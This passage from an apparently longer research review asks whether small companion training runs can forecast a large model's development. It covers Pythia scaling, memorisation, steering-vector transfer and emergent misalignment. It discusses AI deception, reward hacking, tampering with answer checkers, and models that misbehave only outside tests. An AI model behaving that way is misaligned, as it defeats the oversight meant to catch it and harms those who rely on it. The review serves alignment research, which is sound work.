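U is the number of training steps, B is the batch size, C is the length of the training sequences, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. The study checked six combinations of batch size and sequence length with two extra seeds each. A formula like this could help align the checkpoints of a companion and a target that use different batch sizes, at least for a component this basic.

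In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) proposes that a skill needs several parts to be in place at the same time, and that the model gains nothing from having all but one of them. The expected wait for the skill grows exponentially with the number of missing parts. Dong fitted the constants on five Pythia models, then used an early sign, attention to the previous token, to estimate when a skill would appear in six other models. The median error was 5%, or 4% to 13% under other reasonable definitions of when the skill appears.

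This contradicts Baherwani and colleagues less than it seems to, because Dong's method uses an early sign in a run to predict when that same run will learn a skill. It doesn't predict when a run with another seed would learn it. A developer could try the method on the target's early checkpoints, and companions could help identify which sign to watch. But the work is a preprint by one independent researcher, covers models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and depends partly on a mathematical assumption that Dong says is unproven.

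The idea of a random wait also connects runs that learn a skill late with runs that never learn it. Suppose the skill is equally likely to appear at every step, with an average wait of m steps. The share of runs that have learned it by step T is

1 − e^(−T/m)

In a Pythia run of 143,000 steps, 94% of seeds would learn a skill that takes an average of 50,000 steps to appear, but only 51% would learn one that takes an average of 200,000. The other 49% would look incapable, though many would have learned the skill in a longer run. More training may not always help. In Dong's experiments, models that trained for too long on ordinary text before training on the relevant examples could no longer learn the skill.

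### How many companions are enough

If a property arises in a share p of runs, the chance that at least one of n companions shows it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of runs with the property | Chance of seeing it in 10 companions | Companions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |

Ten seeds are therefore enough to reveal a common outcome, but about a third of the time they will miss one that occurs in 10% of seeds. In the earlier cost example, 29 companions trained on the full corpus would use almost 10% of the target's compute, and 299 would use as much as the target. If each companion trained on only as many tokens per parameter as the target, all 299 would cost about $1 million, but a skill that takes a long time to appear would have far fewer training steps in which to do so.

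When none of ten companions shows a property, its true rate could still be as high as about 26%, because a property that common would be absent from all ten runs 5% of the time. Likewise, all ten Pythia runs at 410 million parameters learned to complete the string, but up to about 26% of further runs might fail.

Comparing two groups is harder. Suppose a batch of bad documents raises the share of deceptive models from 10% to 30%. That increase would be alarming, but ten runs in each group would typically produce one deceptive model without the documents and three with them, a difference that could easily arise by chance. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a researcher needs about 62 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. If none of the ten runs without the documents produced a deceptive model, five of the ten runs with them would have to do so before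 the p-value fell below 0.05.

The target is a single run, so even a perfectly known rate doesn't determine how it will turn out. If 10% of runs become deceptive, the target probably won't, and neither outcome would show that the estimate was wrong. When the developer can test the target directly, companions are more useful for explaining the result than for predicting it. If the target has an unwanted behavior that nine of ten companions share, the recipe is probably responsible. If only one companion shares it, the target's seed may be responsible, and another seed might have avoided the problem.

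That reasoning assumes that the target and the companions are equally likely to acquire the habit, which is doubtful when their sizes differ so much. A model 300 times larger could be almost certain to learn a skill that only one companion in ten learns. The counting experiment shows that the chance of learning a skill can also fall as models grow.

Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the chance of success separately from the score of a successful run. A few successful companions at each size may be enough to estimate the score. Estimating the chance of success requires many more runs, because ten runs leave it as uncertain as the failure rate in PolyPythias. Extrapolating from several estimates that uncertain could give almost any value at the target's size.

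## Training histories of different sizes on the same data

The repeated runs in the last two sections mostly use models with fewer than a billion parameters. To find out whether a small model's training history carries over to a much larger one, researchers need to record the histories of both models on the same data. The best public source is the original Pythia suite, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built for this kind of research (*Pythia*, 2023).

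### The Pythia suite

The suite began with eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and later gained two smaller ones. Every model processed the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order, which is the strictest form of "same data". The batch size was also the same, about 2.1 million tokens, so at any given step every model had processed the same text. This was four to eight times the usual batch size for models under a billion parameters, but the team prioritized consistency over performance. The peak learning rate fell with size, from 0.001 for the smallest of the eight to 0.00012 for the two largest.

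The small Pythia models are therefore close to ideal companions for the 12-billion-parameter model, and PolyPythias adds repeated runs at the five smallest sizes. But Pythia is a long way from the recipes of 2026:

| | Pythia-12B | Recent large models |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 25 trillion (Nemotron 3 Super) |
| Tokens per active parameter | 25 | about 1,300 (Trinity Large) |
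| Tokens per batch | 2.1 million | about 25 million (Nemotron 3 Super) |
| Longest training sequence | 2,048 tokens | a million tokens (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) |
| Design | dense | mixture of experts (Trinity Large) |

The second row probably matters most. Pythia's largest model was trained on close to the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, while its small models were trained far past the optimum for their size (the 70-million-parameter model got about 4,300 tokens per parameter). The suite has no large model trained as far past the optimum as current large models are.

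### What matches across sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched the Pythia models at every checkpoint for circuits. A circuit is the smallest set of connections that a model needs for a task. To test a candidate circuit, they fed signals from a misleading version of the prompt into the rest of the model. The circuit passed if the model kept at least 80% of its normal performance.

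The study used four simple tasks. In one, Anna and Ben go to a shop, Anna hands over a drink, and the model has to name Ben as the person who receives it. In another, a war starts in 1732 and the model has to give a later year for its end. Models of most sizes learned each task after about the same number of tokens. Induction heads formed in most models soon after 2 billion tokens (step 1,000). The heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

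Models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters also solved the name task in similar ways, although the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used. The individual heads involved changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, when others took over. A companion might therefore show how a target solves a task, but not which of the target's parts carry out each step.

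A window of 2 to 8 billion tokens looks narrow on a chart of the whole run, but it spans a fourfold difference in training tokens. Larger models didn't always learn sooner. On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which have more possible solutions.

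Broader studies agree on the general course of development. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with three architectures and two training sets. Every model's predictions first followed the frequency of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. Word frequency, sequence frequency and similarity of meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. This is strong evidence that models follow a common course of development, but an account of average word prediction can leave out nearly everything safety researchers care about.

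*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tested simple skills in several model families. The skills emerged in a consistent order, with combined skills after their parts, but at different absolute times. A companion run should therefore be able to show that a model learns to copy a word before it learns to copy and translate it, even if, as Baherwani and colleagues found, the order of equally hard skills is random.

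### Which clock to use

A companion's checkpoints could also be matched with the target's by the loss they have reached, instead of by tokens processed or share of the run completed.

Take the earlier example of a target with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter companion that trains on 67 billion tokens to match the target's tokens per parameter. Suppose a skill appears in the companion after 6.7 billion tokens, a tenth of the way through its run. For the loss, one can use a formula that Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, fitted to the larger Pythia models, with some constants borrowed from Hoffmann and colleagues:

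L = 1.69 + 119.09/N^0.246 + 410.7/D^0.28

The companion's loss at that point is 1.69 + 0.73 + 0.73 = 3.15. The target's second term is only 0.18, so it reaches a loss of 3.15 when its third term has fallen to 1.28, after about 0.9 billion tokens.

| Clock | When the skill should appear in the target |
|---|---|
| Loss reached | after 0.9 billion tokens |
| Tokens processed | after 6.7 billion tokens |
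| Share of the run completed | after 2 trillion tokens |

The earliest and latest forecasts differ by a factor of more than 2,000. The loss forecast is the roughest, because the formula describes runs that have finished and the target is far larger than any Pythia model. With 25 million tokens per batch, 0.9 billion tokens would be only 36 steps, and the learning rate has barely begun to rise by then.

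Pythia can be used to test some of this. Its models all trained on the same number of tokens, so matching checkpoints by tokens or by share of the run gives the same result, but matching by loss gives a different one. The 160-million-parameter and 2.8-billion-parameter models both formed induction heads after around 2 billion tokens. The formula implies that the larger model reaches the smaller one's loss at that point after only 0.4 billion tokens, so matching by loss would predict the heads too early. Matching by tokens works better for a component this basic. Matching by share of the run would be implausible here, since it would put induction heads at about 170 billion tokens in a 25-trillion-token run.

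Even comparisons by tokens seen need a correction when runs use different batch sizes. Comparing Pythia models with each other doesn't reveal this, because they all used the same batch size. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found that models trained with smaller batches needed more steps but fewer tokens to form induction heads. A frontier run with twelve times Pythia's batch size would probably form them after fewer steps than Pythia did, but after more tokens.

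Matching checkpoints of different-sized models by loss works better for broad abilities. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. They plotted average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks against loss, tokens, steps and compute. The curves for different sizes largely overlapped when plotted against loss. Larger models were ahead at equal numbers of tokens or steps, while smaller ones were generally ahead at equal compute.

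The agreement extended to individual predictions. Larger models had also finished learning the words that the 1.3-billion-parameter model finished learning a tenth of the way through its run. But on other words, the small model got steadily worse, while larger models got worse and then recovered. Someone with only the small model's history would have wrongly expected the larger models to keep getting worse on those words.

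Xia and colleagues also generated text to which the 125-million-parameter model assigned high probability and the 30-billion-parameter model did not. The result was grammatical nonsense. All the models assigned such text increasing probability at first. The probability then levelled off in the smallest model and later fell in the larger ones. Equal loss is therefore a good guide to average ability but does not guarantee equal behaviour, as Zhao and colleagues' restarted models also showed.

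Checkpoints from a companion run and a frontier model can be matched by loss only down to the lowest loss the companion reaches. On tasks that large OPT models learned late, accuracy rose sharply only once the loss fell below about 2.1. A companion that never reaches that loss has no checkpoint to match that stage, however long it trains.

The main support for the share clock is still the common shape of loss curves that Qiu and colleagues found. *Scaling with Collapse* proposes using the small models' rescaled curve as a reference during a large run. The developer would treat a departure from the curve as a sign that something had gone wrong. This use doesn't require any skill to appear at the same share of the run in small and large models.

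### Changes to the data

A companion run is most useful for testing the effect of a change, and Pythia includes one such test. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues went back to a checkpoint 7% before the end of training and repeated the rest of the run with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

The change reduced bias at every model size on a test of whether the model links occupations to stereotypical pronouns. The effect seemed to grow with model size, and at 6.9 billion parameters the preference reversed. A small companion run would have shown the right direction but probably underestimated the effect. There was only one run per condition, but each continued run was closely matched with its original because they shared 93% of their training.

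The order of the data, by contrast, seems to matter more in small models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models from 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty, and added some runs at 1 billion parameters. The models went through the same broad phases in every order, but the order affected stability late in training, most strongly in the small models. So if a batch of bad documents did more harm early than late in a small companion, the difference might shrink in the target model. It would be unwise to assume the size of either effect carries over to the target without at least one intermediate model to show the trend.

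### Where small models go their own way

Small and large models differ most late in training. In the last of the four phases Fehlauer and colleagues describe, models trained from different seeds slowly return to agreement, except for the smallest models, which never do. By the end of training, seeds agreed strongly on tokens that the model could predict almost with certainty. They agreed less on the remaining tokens, and about equally whether those tokens were moderately or very hard to predict. The largest models in the study had only 410 million parameters, so the results don't show how far agreement recovers in a model of frontier size.

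Small models can also get worse. When Godey and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on text from the Pile, it rose late in training for models of up to 410 million parameters. The table compares the best and final checkpoints of the 160-million one:

| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 46.5% | 43.2% |
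| StoryCloze (story endings) | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 40.3% | 38.0% |

Their explanation concerns the last layer. A model of width d turns each context into d numbers, and the output layer uses these to compute a score for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If d were 1, and the output weights for "cat", "dog" and "fish" were 1, 2 and 3, then "fish" would be the most likely word whenever the single number was positive, and "cat" whenever it was negative. No context could make "dog" the most likely. Greater width relaxes this limit, which researchers call the softmax bottleneck, but a narrow model still can't produce the right probabilities for every context.

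To find out how much width is enough, Godey and colleagues trained new output layers, restricted to fewer dimensions, on the finished features of several larger models. Performance began to drop below about 1,000 dimensions, whatever the size of the larger model. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model has a width of 768, and its 410-million-parameter model has a width of 1,024.

They then tracked the output layers through training. In small models, the layer's strength at first became more evenly spread over its available directions. Then it abruptly concentrated in a few directions, at about the time performance dropped. The timing fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation. The experiment with restricted layers shows that narrow outputs limit a model, but not that they cause its performance to decline. The explanation also does not easily account for the worsening loss at 410 million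 parameters, because the abrupt change in the output layer appeared only in smaller models.

Companions should therefore have a width of at least about 1,000. Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model has a width of 2,048, but it was trained on only 300 tokens per parameter, while a companion of that size trained on 20 trillion tokens would get 20,000. Nobody seems to have shown that a width of 2,048 prevents a decline in a run that long. If the companion's loss starts to rise while the target's is still falling, its later checkpoints are no longer a model of the target's development.

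Some changes that occur late in a large model's training never occur in small models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues tested models on arithmetic and trivia questions and counted how often the relevant numbers or names had appeared in the training text so far. After step 65,000, or 45% of the run, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms had appeared more often. Smaller models mostly showed no such link, because they rarely answered correctly however common the terms were. Training a 410-million-parameter model with ten different seeds would therefore not have revealed the change.

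### Predicting which passages a model memorises

A developer may want to know in advance whether a model will memorise a particular passage, such as somebody's medical record. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether smaller Pythia models, or early checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model, could predict what that model would memorise by the end of training. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens from the training text, reproduced the next 32 exactly.

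Precision is the share of passages memorised by the predictor that the finished large model also memorised. Recall is the share of passages memorised by the finished large model that the predictor also memorised. The compute column uses the 6ND rule.

| Predictor | Share of the 12B run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, finished | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 410M, finished | 3.4% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
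| 1B, finished | 8.3% | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| 2.8B, finished | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 6.9B, finished | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B, early checkpoint | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12B, early checkpoint | 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
| 12B, middle checkpoint | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B, late checkpoint | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Suppose the large model memorises 1,000 passages. By these figures, the 1-billion-parameter companion would memorise about 550, including 512 of those 1,000. If the companion has memorised the medical record, the large model almost certainly will too. If it hasn't, the developer has learned little, because the companion would miss 488 of the passages the large model memorises. Most of the companion's errors would therefore be false reassurances, which do much more harm to privacy than false alarms.

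At equal compute, finished small models did better than early checkpoints. The 1-billion-parameter model matched the first checkpoint's recall with about half the compute. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The comparison isn't quite like for like, since the checkpoint analysis focused on the first 23 million sequences, which even the earliest checkpoint had processed. An early checkpoint is an even weaker guide for text later in the run, because it hasn't trained on that text yet.

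Some of the missing recall may be due to chance. Two 12-billion-parameter runs with different seeds would presumably memorise somewhat different passages, and a companion can't be expected to predict the target better than a second such run would. Pythia has no second run of the target with a different seed, so it can't be used to measure this limit. A developer could also train ten companions with different seeds and flag any passage that at least one of them memorised. This would raise recall and lower precision, but by how much is unknown.

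Later work has had more success predicting general patterns of memorisation than the memorisation of particular passages. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) estimates how strongly a model remembers text from each part of the training run, and for how long. It compares the change in performance on text the model has just trained on with the change on text it hasn't yet reached. The pattern in the 410-million-parameter model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion one well. The patterns in the 70- and 160-million-parameter models predicted it less well, possibly because their training was unstable.

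*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds much earlier signs of memorisation in Pythia than the exact-match test did. The loss on passages the model would later memorise diverged from the loss on comparison passages within the first 1,000 steps, under 1% of the run. By step 10,000, the model could reproduce over 80% of the tokens in those passages, almost double the figure for the comparison passages.

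This suggests that a finer measure could make early checkpoints more useful. But two groups of passages can have clearly different averages even when many of their individual scores overlap. Some of the early gap may also come from repetitive or common text, which is easy to predict before the model has trained on that particular copy. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on studying how models change during training, still lists predicting which specific passages will be memorised as an open problem.

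### When an early checkpoint is the better guide

The comparison at equal compute suits a developer who hasn't started the target run and would need extra compute for every prediction. Once the run is under way, a developer who plans to finish it anyway can use its checkpoints with no extra training, only storage and testing. The 12-billion-parameter model's own checkpoint at 86% of training had a recall of 91.6%, higher than any smaller model's.

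Companions are the better choice before the run starts, and for findings that held across a wide range of sizes in Pythia and OPT. These include the broad sequence of phases, the order in which a skill and its components appear, the general method a model uses for a simple skill, and the direction of some effects of the data. A companion can also reach the end of the corpus before the target does. If a small model has already memorised a passage that the target will see in the last month of its run, that result is worth acting on.

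The target model's own checkpoints are better than companion runs for studying exact timing, anything small models can't do, and the late part of a run, where small models may have declined. They also come from the same seed as the finished model. Finding half of a worrying skill in an early checkpoint is more informative about the finished model than finding it in a companion.

A developer could move suspect passages to the start of the data, so that an early checkpoint can be tested for memorisation of them. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggested this because, in their analysis, the 12-billion-parameter model's memorised passages were spread evenly over the run, which implied that position hardly mattered. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* found that data order does matter. The two studies measure memorisation differently, so both may be right, but a passage that the model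 forgets after an early test might have stayed memorised if it had appeared near the end of the data.

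## Safety experiments: which findings on small models held on larger ones

The Pythia models never went through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers appear only after it. Researchers have mostly studied those behaviours in finished models of different sizes. Methods for correcting a fault in a smaller model have usually kept working on models up to about nine times as large. Measurements of how often a fault occurs have carried over much less well.

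### Training methods

A broad test of training methods appeared in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to search for ways to correct ten faults in small models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour, look at the scores and try again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

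share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.60 to 0.90 therefore gets 75%. For each fault, the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any of them. Chen and colleagues threw out methods that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

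They then applied a leading method for each fault to a larger model and tested it on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

| Fault | Best share on the small model | Small model → larger model | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | 41% | Llama 3B → Phi 14B | 4.7 |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma 2B → Gemma 9B | 4.5 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi 3.8B → Phi 14B | 3.7 |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama 3B → Llama 8B | 2.7 |
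| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen 2B → Qwen 4B | 2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B | 2 |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo 7B → Phi 14B | 2 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi 3.8B → Olmo 7B | 1.8 |

The method improved the larger model in all ten cases. In four of them, the larger model came from a different developer's family, so the method worked despite differences in training data and design as well as size.

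The test is a little easier than it looks because Chen and colleagues chose each method for its high score on the unseen benchmark at the small size, then used the same benchmark at the larger size. The gaps in model size are also small. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 4.7 covers only about a quarter of the distance between a 1-billion-parameter companion and a 300-billion-parameter target. And nobody knew that a method worked on the larger model until that model had been trained with it. A developer can use small models in this way to find promising corrections, but a correction that works is little evidence of how the fault arose.

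### Steering vectors

Other researchers have tried to move a steering vector from one model to another. The vector has one number for each feature, so a vector from a narrow model doesn't fit a wider model. For example, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model has 2,048 features per token, and the 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, solved this with a matrix. Every model has an output layer that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and models in the same family share a vocabulary. The team took 100,000 tokens and found the matrix A that best turned the small model's output vectors into the large model's. To steer the large model, they replaced its features h with

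h + αAv

where v is the small model's steering vector and α sets the strength. They tried seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and acceptance of changes to the model's goals, using questions with two possible answers. In most cases, vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models shifted the 8-billion-parameter model's answers much as its own vectors did.

Upadhyay and colleagues use this result to support their case for analog models, but they overstate it. They write that token vectors keep almost the same arrangement from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and that the method can translate any steering vector. Lee and colleagues found this agreement in the output vectors of the larger Llama models but not in their input vectors, which matters little here because the method doesn't use input vectors. The Gemma 2 models are a more serious exception because they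 agreed poorly with one another. The Llama steering tests also stopped at 8 billion parameters.

Lee and colleagues had no information about the models' training data and assumed it overlapped heavily within each family. Meta made its 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llamas partly by pruning and distilling larger ones, so these small models may resemble the 8-billion-parameter model more than a companion trained from scratch would.

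Steering vectors can still transfer between Gemma 2 models despite the poor agreement. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted their map to the models' internal features on ordinary text instead of to the output vectors. On most of the tasks they tried, vectors from the 2-billion-parameter model then had about the same effect on the 9-billion-parameter model as vectors found in that model directly.

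Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, used a similar map to reduce unsafe tool calls, which are harmful requests that a model makes to outside software. They covered the largest gap of the three studies:

| Study | Small model → larger model | Size ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3 1B → 8B | 8 | similar to the larger model's own vectors in most cases |
| Bello and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 4.5 | similar to the larger model's own vectors on most tasks |
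| Bonás and colleagues | Ministral 3 8B → 14B | 1.8 | fewer unsafe tool calls |
| Bonás and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B → 70B | 8.8 | fewer unsafe tool calls |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the estimated reduction varied about threefold depending on which AI system judged the answers. The borrowed vectors did not consistently work better than vectors found in the larger model. If a developer already has the large model, the main reason to borrow a vector is that the behaviour is easier to provoke or study in the small one.

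Bello and colleagues hypothesize that a simple linear map relates two models' features if the models share a tokenizer and training data. This is encouraging for companions, which would meet that condition better than most public pairs. Bello and colleagues suggest that a developer could measure how a new dataset changes the small model's features, then use the map to estimate the effect on the large model without retraining it. This is still only a suggestion, and they say it is unclear whether a 100-million-parameter model could steer a 70-billion-parameter one.

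Fitting any of these maps requires the output vectors or internal features of both models, so the large model must already exist. A steering vector from a companion could help correct the large model after training but could not be used to predict its behavior beforehand.

Upadhyay and colleagues cite two further studies. One, led by their coauthor Narmeen Oozeer, moved vectors from a 0.5-billion-parameter model to models with 1.5 and 3 billion. Upadhyay and colleagues report that the transferred vectors worked nearly as well as the larger models' own. According to Bello and colleagues, this study mainly used a more complicated, nonlinear map and got mixed or negative results with a linear one.

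In the other experiment, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on a small model's answers. Upadhyay and colleagues claim that GPT-4 recovered over 90% of its performance on "standard alignment benchmarks". This is questionable, since two of the three benchmarks they name, MMLU and APPS, test knowledge and programming rather than alignment. The experiment also concerns whether a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, which it could do even if the two had developed in completely different ways.

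### How often small models become misaligned

Emergent misalignment occurs when a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, and the model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which nobody directly trained it to do. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so researchers can repeat the experiment on models of many sizes.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. They trained the same models on secure code for comparison, because any fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat worse. An AI judge then scored the models' completions of 240 neutral sentence openings from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored.

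| Model | Total parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4B to 120B | no significant effect | no significant effect |

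Only two models showed a significant effect with both seeds, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. The effect was close to zero in the smallest models. A developer who relied on a companion with a few billion parameters would have concluded that training on insecure code was harmless.

The evidence for a threshold at 200 billion parameters is weaker than this suggests. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed a larger effect with its first seed than Qwen3-235B did with either, but its result was too noisy to count. The threshold also depends on counting total parameters. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models that use about 37 and 22 billion parameters per token, fewer than the dense Llama-3.1-70B. Models that behaved better before fine-tuning also tended to worsen more, so size wasn't the only influence.

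Bad medical advice produced a different pattern. It made all 12 models significantly more misaligned, and the effect grew with size (a correlation of 0.90). Tests on a small companion would have revealed the danger here but underestimated it. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter, because their test questions about harm and safety are much closer to reckless medical advice than to insecure code.

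Their checkpoints also show when the misalignment appeared. With insecure code, the models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint before misalignment became significant. For Qwen3-235B, that checkpoint came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. With medical advice, misalignment appeared earlier, after models had learned 39% of the task. Most of the small models never became misaligned in the insecure-code runs, so they could not have helped to determine when the change happens.

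Other studies have found plenty of misalignment in small models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. On 168 unrelated prompts, the copies gave misaligned answers 27%, 35% and 27% of the time, respectively. In a separate test with nine prompts, 76% to 82% of their answers were coherent, so the models had not simply broken down.

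By contrast, *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports significant misalignment in only one of six fine-tuned models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, at a rate of 18%. Half of the training data for those six models was ordinary chat, which suppressed the effect, and the two studies used different prompts. The comparison therefore doesn't show that misalignment becomes rarer between 3 and 9 billion parameters.

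The format of the training examples also affects the rate of misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote examples without changing their content, for instance by turning medical advice into computer code. This cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5% in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. A companion's rate is therefore informative about a target's only if both models are trained on the same examples in the same format and are given the same test.

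Li and colleagues also found that the internal direction associated with misalignment depends on the training data. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, training on medical advice and training on financial advice produced similar directions, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned. So a correction found on a companion could fail or do harm if the fault in the target model came from different data.

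Small models are harder to score because a judge can mistake their ignorance for misalignment. The LessWrong post *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes an answer that an AI judge marked as misaligned when the model just didn't know about electrical outlets. A filter for coherence won't remove such answers, because ignorant advice can be fluent. It helps to train a second group of companions on harmless data and compare the two groups, since any ignorance they share cancels out.

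All of these experiments altered a finished model, whereas a companion run would usually test a change to pretraining data. The pronoun experiment on Pythia is a better precedent for that. As in the medical advice experiment, the effect had the same direction at every size and was apparently stronger in larger models. OpenAI's experiment with stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs used one model size, so it can't show whether the effects depend on size. A companion's estimate is not always a minimum for the effect in a larger model, because the order of the data mattered more in small Pythia-style models than in larger ones.

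### Behaviours that need more ability

Some behaviours require skills that a companion may not have. One example is behaving well only during tests, which requires a model to tell a test from real use. Suppose that a model misbehaves whenever it takes a situation for real use:

| How often the model judges the situation correctly | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 55% |
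| 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

The first model has the same disposition as the last but hides it badly, so an ordinary safety test would catch it. This is an argument for companions, because a small model might reveal what a large one would conceal. But the argument holds only if the small model acquires the disposition. A model that can't distinguish tests from real use gains nothing in training from treating them differently, so it may never learn to do so.

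Long plans are also hard to test on small models because errors compound with each step. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step plan in 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If a companion never carries out a harmful plan, researchers need to check whether it can carry out a harmless plan of the same length before they treat the result as evidence of safety.

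### Why reinforcement learning is hard to copy

The same arithmetic makes reinforcement learning difficult to reproduce on a small model. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training compares every attempt with the average of its group:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training strengthens the behaviour in attempts with a positive advantage and weakens it in those with a negative one. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the rewards are all equal, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that task. The next table assumes a 20-step task with 16 attempts per group and a reward only for finishing.

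| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Groups with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0015% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 95% | 36% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |

A target that gets each step right 95% of the time would learn from nearly every group, while a companion at 50% would learn from about one in 65,000. More seeds would hardly help, because they would all be stuck at the same point.

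Developers can give the small model easier tasks, reward partial progress or first train it on worked examples. Each of these changes the training recipe and may alter the behavior that safety researchers want to study. If the target model learns to tamper with the program that checks its answers, for example, a companion with easier tasks might have no incentive to tamper, while one rewarded for partial progress might find a shortcut that doesn't exist in the target's training. Neither would reliably show when the target began tampering.

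A developer could instead keep a capable model and shorten the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's description of its "smaller-scale" training in August 2026 would fit either a smaller model or a shorter run. A shorter run on the target model avoids the problem of missing rewards but, like a shortened pretraining run, can't show what happens later in training.

### Looking for precursors

A companion that can't show the full behaviour might still show a precursor, meaning an earlier or simpler sign of it. Chen and colleagues' work gives some support for this, because they could measure all ten faults in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Their deception tests, for instance, check whether a model under pressure asserts something it otherwise treats as false. This fault is much simpler and less serious than scheming, and the study did not track whether it develops into scheming in larger models.

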